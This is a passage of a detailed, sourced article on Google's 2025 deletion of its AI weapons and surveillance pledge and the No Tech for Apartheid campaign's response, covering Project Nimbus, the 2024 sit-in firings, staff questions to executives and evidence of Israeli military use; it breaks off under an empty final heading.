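# No Tech for Apartheid's response to Google's removal of its AI weapons pledge

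## 2018 to January 2025: the pledge, Project Nimbus and the worker campaign

No Tech for Apartheid is a campaign by Google and Amazon workers and outside groups to end Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which the two companies supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. In February 2025 the campaign condemned Google for deleting a promise not to build AI for weapons or for some kinds of surveillance. Under pressure from its staff, Google had made that promise in June 2018 as part of its AI Principles, the published rules for its AI work. The promise had qualifications, and much of the later argument is about them.

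### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

In September 2017 Google signed a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, a programme for analysing drone footage with AI. According to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the deal was part of a wider push by Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, to sell cloud services to the government. Staff and management disagreed about how directly the work contributed to killing. Firstpost reported that executives said the tools served non-offensive tasks and would help save lives, but the software was meant to help people detect and identify targets in drone images. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, wrote that such capabilities could improve drone strike targeting.

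About 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018, and by early June more than 4,600 had signed. Some also resigned, although the number is uncertain. A source told Firstpost that at least 13 had left, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recalls that management at first refused to change course. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would complete the contract but not renew it when it expired in March 2019.

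Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles. They opened with seven objectives, e.g., that AI should be socially beneficial and accountable to people. A separate section (the 2018 pledge) listed four kinds of application that Google would not "design or deploy":

1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause "overall harm";
2. weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
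3. tools that collect or exploit information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms";
4. anything with a purpose contrary to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

None of the four items bans military work outright. The first is barely a ban, since Google could proceed despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks and added suitable safeguards. The second is firmer, but the words "principal purpose" narrow it. Object recognition, data storage and translation all have many uses, so an army could arguably use them to choose targets without injury being their principal purpose. The words "or implementation" seem to broaden the clause by covering how a technology is used as well as how it is designed. Kelleher complained at the time that nobody could tell which weapons the clause covered. The third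 item permits surveillance within international norms but doesn't name them, a gap Kelleher also pointed out. The fourth applies to a technology's purpose, not its effects.

Directly below the list, Google wrote that it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Google gave no outside body the power to judge whether it had kept the pledge.

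The seventh objective also matters for what Google later sold through its cloud business. It said that, in weighing likely uses of a technology, Google would consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer, or developing custom solutions. General-purpose AI is sold in the same form to every customer, while custom AI is built or adapted for one of them, such as an army. The distinction suggests that Google would hold itself less responsible for general-purpose AI than for custom AI. Kelleher, citing CNBC, reported that Google had also softened its wording on harmful uses from earlier guidelines, reportedly because it could not control every use of its technology.

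The pledge's wording leaves unclear whether it would have barred Project Maven itself. Executives said the tools merely analysed images, while protesters held that finding targets for drones directly facilitates injury. The pledge did not stop Google from working with the Pentagon. In December 2022, the Defense Department chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle as suppliers for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (Lopez, 2022). The contract has a ceiling of $9 billion across the four companies and covers access to unclassified, secret and top-secret data (Copp and O'Brien, 2022). The pledge's four exclusions remained in place throughout, and they appear word for word in a later version of the principles that Google published before the 2025 change.

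### Project Nimbus

By then Google already had a large contract with Israel's government. The Finance Ministry announced in April 2021 that Google and Amazon had won the tender for Project Nimbus, and executives of Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services signed the seven-year contract in May. It reportedly requires Google to set up a secure version of its cloud on Israeli soil, according to TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel*.

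Google and Israel's Ministry of Finance have described the customer for Nimbus differently. Pichai called Nimbus a request for proposals from the ministry. KQED reported his description alongside the ministry's own, in which the Accountant General leads the project with other state bodies, including the Israel National Digital Agency. In a second report, KQED quoted the ministry as saying the cloud was for "the government, the defense establishment and others". Google has maintained that the work is not directed at military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence, but leaked documents later cast doubt on that claim.

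Google signed Nimbus almost three years after publishing the pledge and nearly four years before removing it. That timing alone does not show a breach. The pledge allowed work for armed forces, so the Israeli military's use of Nimbus would not be enough to show one either. Outsiders would have to know what the military did with the services and whether Google had supplied its standard products or adapted them, and in 2021 they could not find out either of these things.

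### The campaign

Workers at Google and Amazon were the first to object. In May 2021 separate groups at the two companies sent letters to their managements, and they joined forces after getting no reply, Google software engineer Gabriel Schubiner told Emerging Tech Brew (2022). Schubiner said much of the organising at Google grew out of the effort to cancel Project Maven, and he thought the company had since learned to protect its military contracts from its workers.

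On 12 October 2021 the workers published a letter in *The Guardian*, anonymously for fear of retaliation. Common Dreams' *'A Huge Deal'* (2021) gives the number of signatures at publication as nearly 100 from Google and more than 300 from Amazon. The Google figure is a small fraction of the roughly 4,000 who had signed against Maven three years earlier, but the Maven petition was internal, while this letter attacked the workers' employers in public, so the counts are not directly comparable as measures of support. The signers wrote that Nimbus would allow further surveillance of Palestinians and unlawful collection of their data, and would help Israel to expand illegal settlements. They also noted that the companies had signed the contract in the same week that Israel attacked Gaza, killing nearly 250 people. They demanded that both companies stop contracting with "any and all militarized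 organizations in the U.S. and beyond", including the US Defense Department, the immigration enforcement agency ICE and local police.

More than 40 organisations launched No Tech for Apartheid the next day in support of the letter, which by then had over 500 signatures. The founders included MPower Change, a Muslim-led group in the United States, and Jewish Voice for Peace, a Jewish group that opposes Israeli policy towards Palestinians. Others included the Adalah Justice Project, the American Friends Service Committee, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the movement to boycott Israel (Common Dreams, 2021). "Apartheid" is the founders' description of Israeli rule over Palestinians. Their central demand was an end to the Nimbus contract. The director of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said in the launch statement that nothing less would be acceptable (Fight for the Future,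 *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers*, 2021).

The campaign therefore combined workers inside the companies with advocacy groups outside them from the start. The outside groups brought in more supporters. In Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022), the workers reported that over 50 groups had endorsed them and almost 40,000 people had sent petitions to executives. Street protests followed in September 2022, along with a list of demands to Google's executives that included rejecting future defence contracts, funding relief for Palestinians and protecting workers' freedom of speech, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). Inside Google, members spoke at company meetings and handed out flyers from tables in the offices. Zelda Montes, a software engineer who had worked at YouTube since 2022, said in Michigan Public's *Google worker says the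 company is 'silencing our voices'* (2024) that she first heard of Nimbus in late 2023, which she took as a sign of how little her colleagues knew about it.

In the spring of 2024, six months into the war in Gaza, TIME put No Tech for Apartheid's inner circle at about 40 Google employees. In March, Google fired an engineer who had disrupted an Israeli technology event in New York. Two other workers told TIME that they had resigned over Nimbus.

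### The sit-ins and dismissals of April 2024

On 16 April 2024, more than 100 people took part in the campaign's protests at Google offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. Alba and Love (2024) reported in *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest* that protesters in New York and Sunnyvale sat in for nearly ten hours and broadcast the protest online. The Sunnyvale protesters chose the floor where Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has his office. Montes described the New York sit-in to Michigan Public as mostly a long wait. The protesters played cards and hung a 15-foot banner reading "No tech for genocide" (a charge Israel rejects) over a staircase. Security staff warned them that they would face arrest if they stayed, and about eight hours later police led away the four who still refused to leave, including Montes. Police arrested nine people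 in the two cities on trespassing charges.

Google dismissed 28 employees the following evening. Montes's dismissal notice cited the code of conduct and the company's policy on harassment, discrimination and retaliation. Google dismissed more employees the next week, after what it called further investigation of people who had worn masks or gone without badges, but gave no new total. The campaign had put the first round at 30 rather than 28. According to 10News, the campaign counted "over 20" dismissals in the second round and more than 50 in all.

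The two sides also disagreed about whether everyone dismissed had taken part in the sit-ins. On the night of the first dismissals, No Tech for Apartheid (2024) said that Google had fired workers who "did not directly participate", and called the firings retaliation. *‘These mass, illegal firings will not stop us’* (Berger, 2024) reports Google's response that such claims were "just nonsense" and that it had live-stream footage and complaints from colleagues to prove it. After the second round of dismissals, Google repeated that everyone dismissed had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity inside our buildings".

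These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the campaign counted only people who had sat in, while Google counted anyone who had taken part in disruption indoors, which is a wider group. One dismissed worker, a Palestinian-American who used the name Oreo, described his case to Berger (2024) in *Ex-Googler and Palestinian-American fired for opposing Project Nimbus speaks out*. He said he had entered the building briefly to meet the protesters and pose for a group photograph, had chanted and held a sign away from the offices, and had then left and not returned. By his account, nobody at Google questioned him before the email arrived. If that is accurate, he did not sit in, but he was in the building with those who did, and whether he disrupted anything is a matter of judgement. Other cases would be harder for Google to explain. Employees told Alba and Love that some of those dismissed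 had been outside the offices, and that security staff had scanned the badges of only some participants. Google did not set out its evidence against individuals in its public replies, so the claim that it dismissed bystanders has been neither proven nor disproven.

Google also disputed that this was a workers' movement, describing it as a long-running campaign by groups and people "who largely don't work at Google". That is a fair description of the founding organisations, but it fits the sit-ins less well, since Google dismissed dozens of its own employees over them. The campaign lost part of its base inside the company through the dismissals, but promised to continue until Google dropped Nimbus. In June 2024 it announced that more than 1,100 students and young workers in technical fields had pledged not to take jobs at Google or Amazon until the contract ended.

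On 29 April 2024 the dismissed workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces employees' right to act together over their working conditions. Associated Press' *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, Google had dismissed or placed on leave about 50 workers. The workers accused Google of punishing "participation (or perceived participation)" in a peaceful protest, wording that covers both those who sat in and those who say they did not. The docket, NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024), still showed the case as open in May 2026 and listed no document after the original charge, although the board warns that its online list is incomplete. A charge filed by an individual in June 2024, NLRB's *Google/Alphabet* (2024), also alleges retaliation and was still open in June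 2026, but nothing in its public entry connects it to the sit-ins.

The workers' legal difficulty is showing that a protest about a customer is a protest about their own working conditions. John Logan, a professor of labour at San Francisco State University, told Alba and Love that this could be argued, since a say in how others use their product is a key issue for technology workers. But a more recent memo by a board attorney concluded that Microsoft had lawfully fired two organisers of a protest over the war in Gaza, because the event lacked a clear enough tie to their work, as Law360's *NLRB Atty. OKs Microsoft's Gaza Protest Firings* reported in September 2026. Experts said in Law360's *Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections For Political Protest* that the memo illustrated how hard it is to win protection for political advocacy. The memo is one attorney's advice about another company and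 does not decide the Google case. The Google workers' protest may be more closely tied to their work, since it opposed their own employer's contract, but they would still have to answer Google's separate charge that they had blocked colleagues from working.

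## 4 to 12 February 2025: Google removes the pledge and staff question executives

On Tuesday 4 February 2025, Google published new AI Principles without the list of uses it had promised to avoid. Tiku and De Vynck checked a copy in the Internet Archive and reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the list had still been online the previous Thursday. Google announced the new text in a blog post that did not mention the deletion. When a reporter asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred to that post, according to AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

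### The new wording

Google's *AI Principles* now have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The words "weapons" and "surveillance" do not appear under any of them. The closest equivalent to the old list is a commitment to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align Google's AI with user goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

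Little of this is new. Google's principles already included a promise of "appropriate human direction and control" in April 2024, and the 2018 pledge also covered international law and human rights. But the pledge made them grounds for refusing a project, whereas Google now promises procedures that aim at compliance and does not say what it will do if they show that a project falls short. Google also mentions user goals alongside human rights without saying which comes first when they conflict, for example when the user is an army. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) similarly objects that Google promises to "align with" human rights but does not explain how.

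Both versions of Google's principles also commit it to work whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Under the old principles, however, the pledge ruled out certain weapons even if they passed that test. Since February 2025, Google has been free to assess a weapons project like any other, and Google itself decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

In the old text, Google said the list "may evolve" as the company gained experience, so it had never promised to keep the list unchanged. A reader in 2018 would probably still have expected Google to amend the list rather than remove it.

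### What still bound customers

Google's announcement also said that its product policies and terms of use still prohibited illegal use of its services. For cloud customers, the main document is the acceptable use policy, which sets contractual limits on how they may use the service. The version in force in February 2025 (Google, 2023) barred customers from violating the legal rights of others and from illegal activity, including terrorism or violence that can cause death or serious harm. The policy did not mention weapons or military use.

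The policy is a weak substitute for the pledge. It restricts customers, while the pledge restricted what Google itself would design or deploy. It also lists violence as an example of illegal activity, so the most natural reading is that it doesn't restrict lawful military force. If the clause were read as a ban on all violence that can kill, an army could hardly use the service for anything close to combat.

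Google has since revised the policy, and the version online in October 2026 still has no general ban on weapons. It mentions weapons only in the additional rules for Google Maps Platform, which bar customers from assisting any use of weapons that would be, or would probably be, unlawful.

### Google's reasons

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, wrote the announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and international bodies had also published their own frameworks for developing it safely. Manyika and Hassabis described a global competition for leadership in AI, said democracies should lead, and wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other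 things, "supports national security".

Manyika and Hassabis then said Google would choose work consistent with international law and human rights, and would assess in each case whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It would also consider whether a project needed "bespoke research and development" or could rely on general-purpose, widely available technology.

The remark about bespoke work is left over from the old seventh objective, under which Google was also supposed to consider a technology's primary purpose, its uniqueness and the scale of its effects. The new principles include none of these factors, and the distinction between general-purpose and custom work now appears only in the blog post. Manyika and Hassabis did not say how much weight the distinction would carry, or whether any kind of bespoke military work was prohibited. Hassabis told Perrigo (2025) in an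 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that Google's bespoke work would be in areas where it was the best in the world, like cyber defence and biosecurity. Google could depart from this plan without breaking any published rule.

In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), an interview from the week of the staff meeting, Hassabis also said, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He argued that the world had changed, since many companies now offered capable models, some of them open source, and Western democratic values were under threat. Two months later, he told Perrigo that the principles had not changed either, because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms.

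Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026, rejects this account. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) argues that a principle is a commitment made in advance so that one cannot talk oneself out of it later. A promise to weigh each case when it comes up does not meet that standard. Turner also points out that Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, and so cannot consistently say that nothing changed. Turner is right about the text of the principles. The test of benefits and risks is old, as Hassabis says, but it used to apply alongside exclusions that Google has since removed. His claim about values and intent is harder to judge, because it concerns what Google will choose to do without those exclusions.

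The two reasons Hassabis gave also explain less of the deletion than they first seem to. Google's refusal to supply an ordinary model may make little difference if capable models are available everywhere, but the weapons clause did not clearly cover such models. The geopolitical argument is stronger, since a government that feels threatened might want weapons as well as defences. However, Hassabis's examples were defences against cyber and biological attacks, and the 2018 principles had expressly allowed cybersecurity work with the military.

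He told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but noted that some countries were building them. Turner recalls that he and DeepMind had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support such weapons. That pledge is separate from the AI Principles and narrower than the clause Google deleted, which also covered weapons under human control.

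Google removed the pledge two weeks after President Donald Trump took office, with Pichai at the inauguration, which raised the question of whether politics had played a part. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) placed the deletion in a broader shift at large technology companies, citing cuts to diversity programmes at Meta and Amazon. A Google spokesperson, Alex Krasov, told *Wired* that the company had been preparing the changes for much longer. Outsiders have no good way to check this, and even if it is true, Google still chose when to publish the changes.

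### First reactions

The Alphabet Workers Union, which is separate from No Tech for Apartheid but shares some members with it, responded on the day of the change. Its president, the Google software engineer Parul Koul, objected in the union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025) that Google had acted without input from its employees or the public. Koul said staff had long felt that the company "should not be in the business of war". Other employees posted on Memegen, an internal message board. Business Insider saw several of the posts, according to a report carried by Kastle FM. One showed Pichai searching Google for how to become a weapons contractor, and another quoted "Are we the baddies?", a line from a comedy sketch about Nazi soldiers.

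Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that the company would now probably work on deploying technology that can kill people directly. Human Rights Watch was more concerned that employees had lost principles they could cite when they objected to a project, though it was unsure how far Google had followed them. There is some evidence that the principles also influenced management, as Turner credits them with leading Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018.

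Amnesty International called on Google to reverse the decision and on states to pass binding rules. In *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi said that the change enabled Google to sell products that power mass surveillance, drones for semi-automated strikes and software that generates targets. The deletion removed a barrier to some such sales, but Mahmoudi did not identify any that Google had made or planned. The word "ban" also overstates the pledge's limits on surveillance, because it excluded only surveillance that violated international norms.

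On 19 February, three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, sent Pichai seven questions in a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025). They asked why Google had removed the limits, whether it was developing or had deployed anything that could be considered a weapon, and how it would carry out its new promise of human oversight and due diligence. The last question, which was close to Koul's complaint, asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before developing AI that conflicted with the 2018 principles. The senators wanted written answers by 7 March. Neither they nor Google appears to have published a reply.

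### The staff meeting of 12 February

Employees learned of a second change before executives next met with the whole staff. On 5 February, Fiona Cicconi, the chief people officer, told staff by email that Google would no longer set "aspirational" goals for hiring people from underrepresented groups, as Reuters' *Google scraps diversity-based hiring targets* (2025) reported. Google was also reviewing some of its other diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes.

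Employees once argued frankly with management at Google's all-staff meetings, known as TGIF. In 2019, after a wave of employee activism, Pichai cut the meetings to one a month and said they would focus on products and business strategy. Until April 2024, employees could post questions in a tool called Dory and vote for the ones they most wanted answered, and executives usually took the most popular. Google then introduced Ask, an AI tool that merges similar questions into a summary. Employees can vote only for the summary, and executives respond to that.

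*Google now uses AI to moderate staff meetings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that several employees complained that the summaries softened their questions. A Google spokesperson replied that Ask reduced repetition and that executives still faced direct questions on difficult subjects. The spokesperson added that twice as many employees were asking questions and voting as before, though fewer than 1% of employees had asked anything at a TGIF in 2023.

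The fullest public account of the meeting on 12 February is Johana Bhuiyan's *Google defends scrapping AI pledges and DEI goals in all-staff meeting* (2025), in *The Guardian*. Employees had submitted 93 questions about the weapons pledge and more than 100 about DEI. Some came from a coordinated effort by worker groups including No Tech for Apartheid, which had published its own statement on the changes the day before. Bhuiyan does not say how many, so the totals are not a reliable measure of how widely staff shared the campaign's concerns. The questions show that the organisers and others could still raise the subject with executives ten months after Google had dismissed dozens of workers over the sit-ins.

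Ask reduced the 93 questions to one about why Google had removed the section on harmful applications such as weapons and surveillance. The summary mentioned the deletion, which Google's own announcement had not, but it covered only the reasons for it. It left out one employee's question about how the new principles would keep Google's tools from being misused. Another employee had asked executives to speak frankly and without legalese. The third most popular question of the meeting was a complaint that Ask's summaries were terrible, with a request that executives go back to the questions people had actually asked.

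Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, answered the question about the pledge by saying that much had changed since 2018. Google was increasingly being invited into important conversations in fields where it had expertise, such as cybersecurity and biology, and he thought it was "good for society" for the company to take part. He said some of the strict prohibitions in the first version of the principles did not fit well with these more nuanced discussions, but Google still followed the principle that benefits should substantially outweigh risks.

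Walker was more candid than the blog post in acknowledging that the old principles contained strict prohibitions and that these had become inconvenient. But his examples have the same weakness as Hassabis's, since the pledge excluded neither field. Walker's reported answer does not identify any project that the weapons clause had blocked and Google now wanted to take on, which is what an employee worried about weapons would most have needed to hear.

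The executives gave a more specific reason for Google's review of its DEI programmes. Melonie Parker, until then the chief diversity officer, said that Google, as a federal contractor, had to respond to Trump's executive orders against DEI. Pichai, who was in Paris for an AI summit, said that the company's values were enduring but that it had to comply with the law as it changed. In his reported answer, Walker cited no comparable legal requirement to remove the weapons pledge.

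## The campaign's statement of 11 February 2025 and the evidence for it

No Tech for Apartheid's fullest response to the changes is *Google Goes Mask-Off* (2025), a call to Google workers that came out the day before the staff meeting. The campaign treated the deletion of the weapons pledge and the DEI cuts as parts of a single shift towards government contracts. It repeated the demand it had made since 2021, an end to Project Nimbus, but did not ask Google to restore the pledge.

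### Government contracts as the motive

The campaign had better evidence for why Google cut its DEI programmes than for why it dropped the weapons pledge. It wrote that Fiona Cicconi had told staff that Google was dismantling the programmes to insulate government contracts from "risk". That fits the reason Melonie Parker gave at the staff meeting the next day. The campaign quoted no such admission about the pledge. Instead, it asked what reason there could be other than executives wanting to build lucrative military and surveillance products. Google had offered other reasons, such as competition between countries, and the campaign did not answer them.

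The inference is still plausible, because deleting the pledge widened what Google could sell to armed forces. The best support for it is Google's decision to drop a bid in 2018, if Alex Turner is right that the principles were behind that decision. But Google had won Pentagon cloud work with the pledge in place, so the pledge did not prevent military business in general.

To show how much money was at stake, the campaign wrote that the Defense Department accounts for 90% of the value of government AI contracts, but it gave no source. The number probably comes from a series of studies for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The first, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, covers 663 federal contracts from a five-year period with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. More than 95% of the spending fell under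 one industry code, for professional, scientific and technical services, and within that code the Defense Department accounted for 87% of contract value. Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) rounded this to "nearly 90%" in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*.

By February 2025 the figure was out of date and too low. Larson and colleagues had already put the department's share at 95% for new contracts in the year to August 2023, and Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, put it at 98.9% for contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. These later percentages measure potential value, which is much larger than the money agencies have committed ($91.8 billion against $7.2 billion in the latest batch of contracts). The word search also misses AI that agencies buy without using the term, and it may catch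 some contracts only because of the supplier's name. The supplier with the most contracts in the first study was called AI Solutions.

The campaign was right that the Pentagon dominates this market, at least by the only measure it seems to have had. But the percentage covers the whole market, so it doesn't show how much of that money Google was seeking or how much the pledge prevented Google from getting.

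### From Nimbus to custom military AI

The campaign said it had warned for years that contracts like Nimbus would shift Google's internal policies and political stances, because a company with large military customers comes to write its rules to suit them. That could well happen, but the campaign's evidence was mainly that Nimbus came before the pledge was removed. Google had wanted military work since Project Maven, well before Nimbus, and it ran Nimbus for almost four years without deleting the pledge.

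The pledge had nevertheless become awkward for Google's executives. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reports that at an employee question session on 30 October 2024, someone asked Kent Walker how Google made sure its Nimbus work was consistent with the AI Principles. Google removed the relevant clauses three months later. It may therefore have had a motive connected to Nimbus, but no published document shows that executives acted on it.

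The campaign then called Israel's war in Gaza, which it described as a genocide, "a brazen Google Cloud sales demo". It argued that Google could point to the war when selling to other armed forces, and that Google had learned it could supply a military without immediate consequences from international human rights bodies. It did not cite any sales pitch in which Google had used Gaza. Responsible Statecraft reported that the organisers of "IT For IDF", a technology conference for the Israeli military, briefly listed Google as a sponsor in 2024 before removing the company's logo. That suggests Google was interested in the Israeli military as a customer, but it does not show that Google used the war to sell to other armed forces. There was better evidence for the campaign's claim that international bodies were taking an interest in technology suppliers. In October 2024 the UN special rapporteur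 on the occupied Palestinian territory publicly asked for information about companies' involvement in alleged international crimes there.

The campaign was more careful about custom military AI, asking whether Google was now looking to make it openly. It argued that custom AI would involve workers more directly in war and surveillance than Google's "base technologies" did. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, similarly holds that the misuse of general-purpose technology alone should not make a company liable, but that companies should not intentionally provide specific services that facilitate human rights abuses, or deliberately ignore how customers use their products. Google's blog post had not ruled out custom work, so the campaign's question was reasonable, but in February 2025 it was still unanswered.

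The campaign's worry about ordinary users has less to do with the pledge, which restricted the technologies Google built and did not govern how it answered official demands for users' data. The campaign asked how Google could protect people's photos, health information and search histories from the Trump administration when federal agencies had leverage over its business. The incentive it described is real, but the campaign cited no case in which Google had given up data to protect a contract.

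The campaign also said that a mass response by workers was "the only way" to stop executives from abandoning basic ethics. It took the dismissals of April 2024 as proof that organising threatened Google's business. The dismissals show that executives minded the protests, but also that Google could dismiss dozens of protesters and keep the contract. Project Maven is a better precedent for the campaign, though an old one. Current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that workers have lost much of the leverage they had then, and Google went ahead with its 2026 Pentagon agreement despite a letter from nearly 600 staff. Human Rights Watch (2025) instead concluded from the pledge's removal that voluntary guidelines cannot replace regulation and enforceable law. A law would at least stay in force if executives changed their minds, unlike the concession of 2018.

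### A concession and "toothless PR"

The campaign called the limits on weapons and surveillance "specific concessions" that executives had made to the workers who opposed Project Maven, and called their removal a betrayal. But it also wrote that Google's commitment to "just, ethical work" had always been "toothless PR". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the pledge never had any effect, workers gained little from it in 2018 and lost little when Google removed it in 2025. The contradiction isn't quite direct, though, since "toothless PR" refers to Google's commitments on diversity and bias as well as weapons.

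The pledge could be a real concession and still be hard to enforce, because workers won it through pressure but Google kept the power to interpret and delete it. The word "always" in the campaign's statement is harder to defend. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who spent five years putting the principles into practice at Google Cloud, responded to the deletion by writing "The last bastion is gone", VentureBeat reported, which suggests she thought the rule had mattered. A former employee who later filed a complaint about Google's dealings with Israel said that many of their own projects had gone through ethics review and called that process robust, but told *The Washington Post* that "when it came to Israel and Gaza, the opposite was true", according to The Jerusalem Post.

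If this is right, the pledge constrained parts of Google but had little or no effect on Nimbus. That would explain why a campaign about Nimbus thought so poorly of the pledge, and why it asked Google to end the contract instead of restoring the pledge. Google had signed the Nimbus contract while the pledge was in force, so restoring the pledge would not have ended the contract.

### Deleting a rule is not evidence of breaking it

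The campaign claimed that Israel's military had used Google's AI in Gaza and that Nimbus had caused Google to change its policy. It also wrote that Google had now "proven" its ethical commitment was empty all along, which came close to claiming that removing the pledge confirmed the military's use of the AI. Any of these claims could be true while the others were false, and they need different evidence.

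An outsider cannot tell from Google's new principles whether the company had been keeping its pledge. Google might have kept it until February 2025 and then deleted it to take on work it had been refusing, or it might have broken it for years and deleted it to escape the embarrassment. It would have published the same principles in either case. The first explanation may even fit slightly better, since a company that can ignore a rule without consequences has less need to remove it. Whether Israel's military used Google's AI therefore has to be judged from the record of sales, contracts and use, most of which reached the public through leaks.

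### The Israeli military as a customer

Google has worded its denial in two ways. In April 2024 it said that Nimbus was not directed at "highly sensitive or classified military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence services, which does not rule out unclassified military work. In the other version it excluded "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" relevant to weapons or intelligence services, which does not rule out military work unconnected to either. Both versions describe Google's purpose in selling the service rather than how the customer uses it.

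Google also said in April 2024 that the contract was for ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". A few days later, TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* showed that this list was incomplete. TIME had seen a draft contract, dated 27 March 2024, under which Google would charge the Defense Ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The ministry already had a "landing zone", a secure entry point to Google's cloud, and wanted to open it to more units. Google would help with architecture design and automation, which is tailored work but not custom AI. Neither side had signed the draft, but a Google employee had noted on it that they would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". TIME found no evidence that the ministry used Google Cloud to choose targets, and Google declined to comment further.

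The army is also a customer, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). A year later, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* cited internal Google documents that list the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, among the users. According to these documents, Nimbus covers only unclassified work for the ministry and the agency, and a separate contract, code-named "Natrolite", covers classified work. Google's denial about classified workloads may therefore be accurate for Nimbus but leave out the contract that would cover them. Google did not respond when asked whether it was involved in Natrolite. The part of the denial about intelligence services is harder to reconcile with the Shin Bet's use of Nimbus, unless the agency uses it only for routine administration.

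### Use during the war

The most direct public statement about the war came from the commander of the Israeli army's Center of Computing and Information Systems, who said in 2024 that the technology giants' cloud and AI services had given Israel "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. The officer was speaking at the "IT For IDF" conference, in a presentation that showed the logos of Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its partner Local Call revealed the remark, and The Wire repeated it in a republished investigation.

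This is good evidence that civilian cloud services helped the army fight, but the officer did not say which company had supplied what. This matters because the same outlets found that the army stored intelligence from mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's cloud, and that finding is not evidence of Google's role. Israeli security sources also told *+972* that the army had made extensive use of infrastructure built for Nimbus, including both companies' data centres. The campaign went well beyond this evidence when it wrote that the army had celebrated the "indispensable role" of Google's products in killing Palestinians.

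Documents that *The Washington Post* obtained in January 2025 concern only Google. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly made sure Israel's military had access to its AI tools*, a Google employee passed on the Defense Ministry's requests for more access to Vertex, Google's platform for building and running AI models, soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The employee warned that the ministry might otherwise turn to Amazon, and in November thanked a colleague for helping with the request. Middle East Eye reported that the ministry's need was urgent. Requests continued until at least November 2024, when an employee asked for the army to be given access to Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, so that it could build its own assistant for processing documents and audio.

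The documents, reported three weeks before the campaign's statement, make it hard to argue that Google was only a distant supplier to civilian ministries. They show employees working to meet military demand during the war. They do not show what the military did with Vertex, and an assistant that processes documents could be used by a payroll office or an intelligence unit. Engadget's account does not include a response from Google to the documents.

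Sources appear to disagree about whether Israel used Nimbus to identify Palestinians. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, an article about a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, that the Defense Ministry used the Nimbus tools to identify and surveil Palestinians. In EFF's account of what appears to be the same practice, an anonymous Israeli official said that the army identified people in Gaza with software from an Israeli company, Corsight, and with the face matching in Google Photos, a consumer product that EFF treats as separate from Nimbus. If EFF's account is right, the army did use Google's AI for surveillance in the war, but ending Nimbus would not necessarily have prevented it.

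### What Google could see and stop

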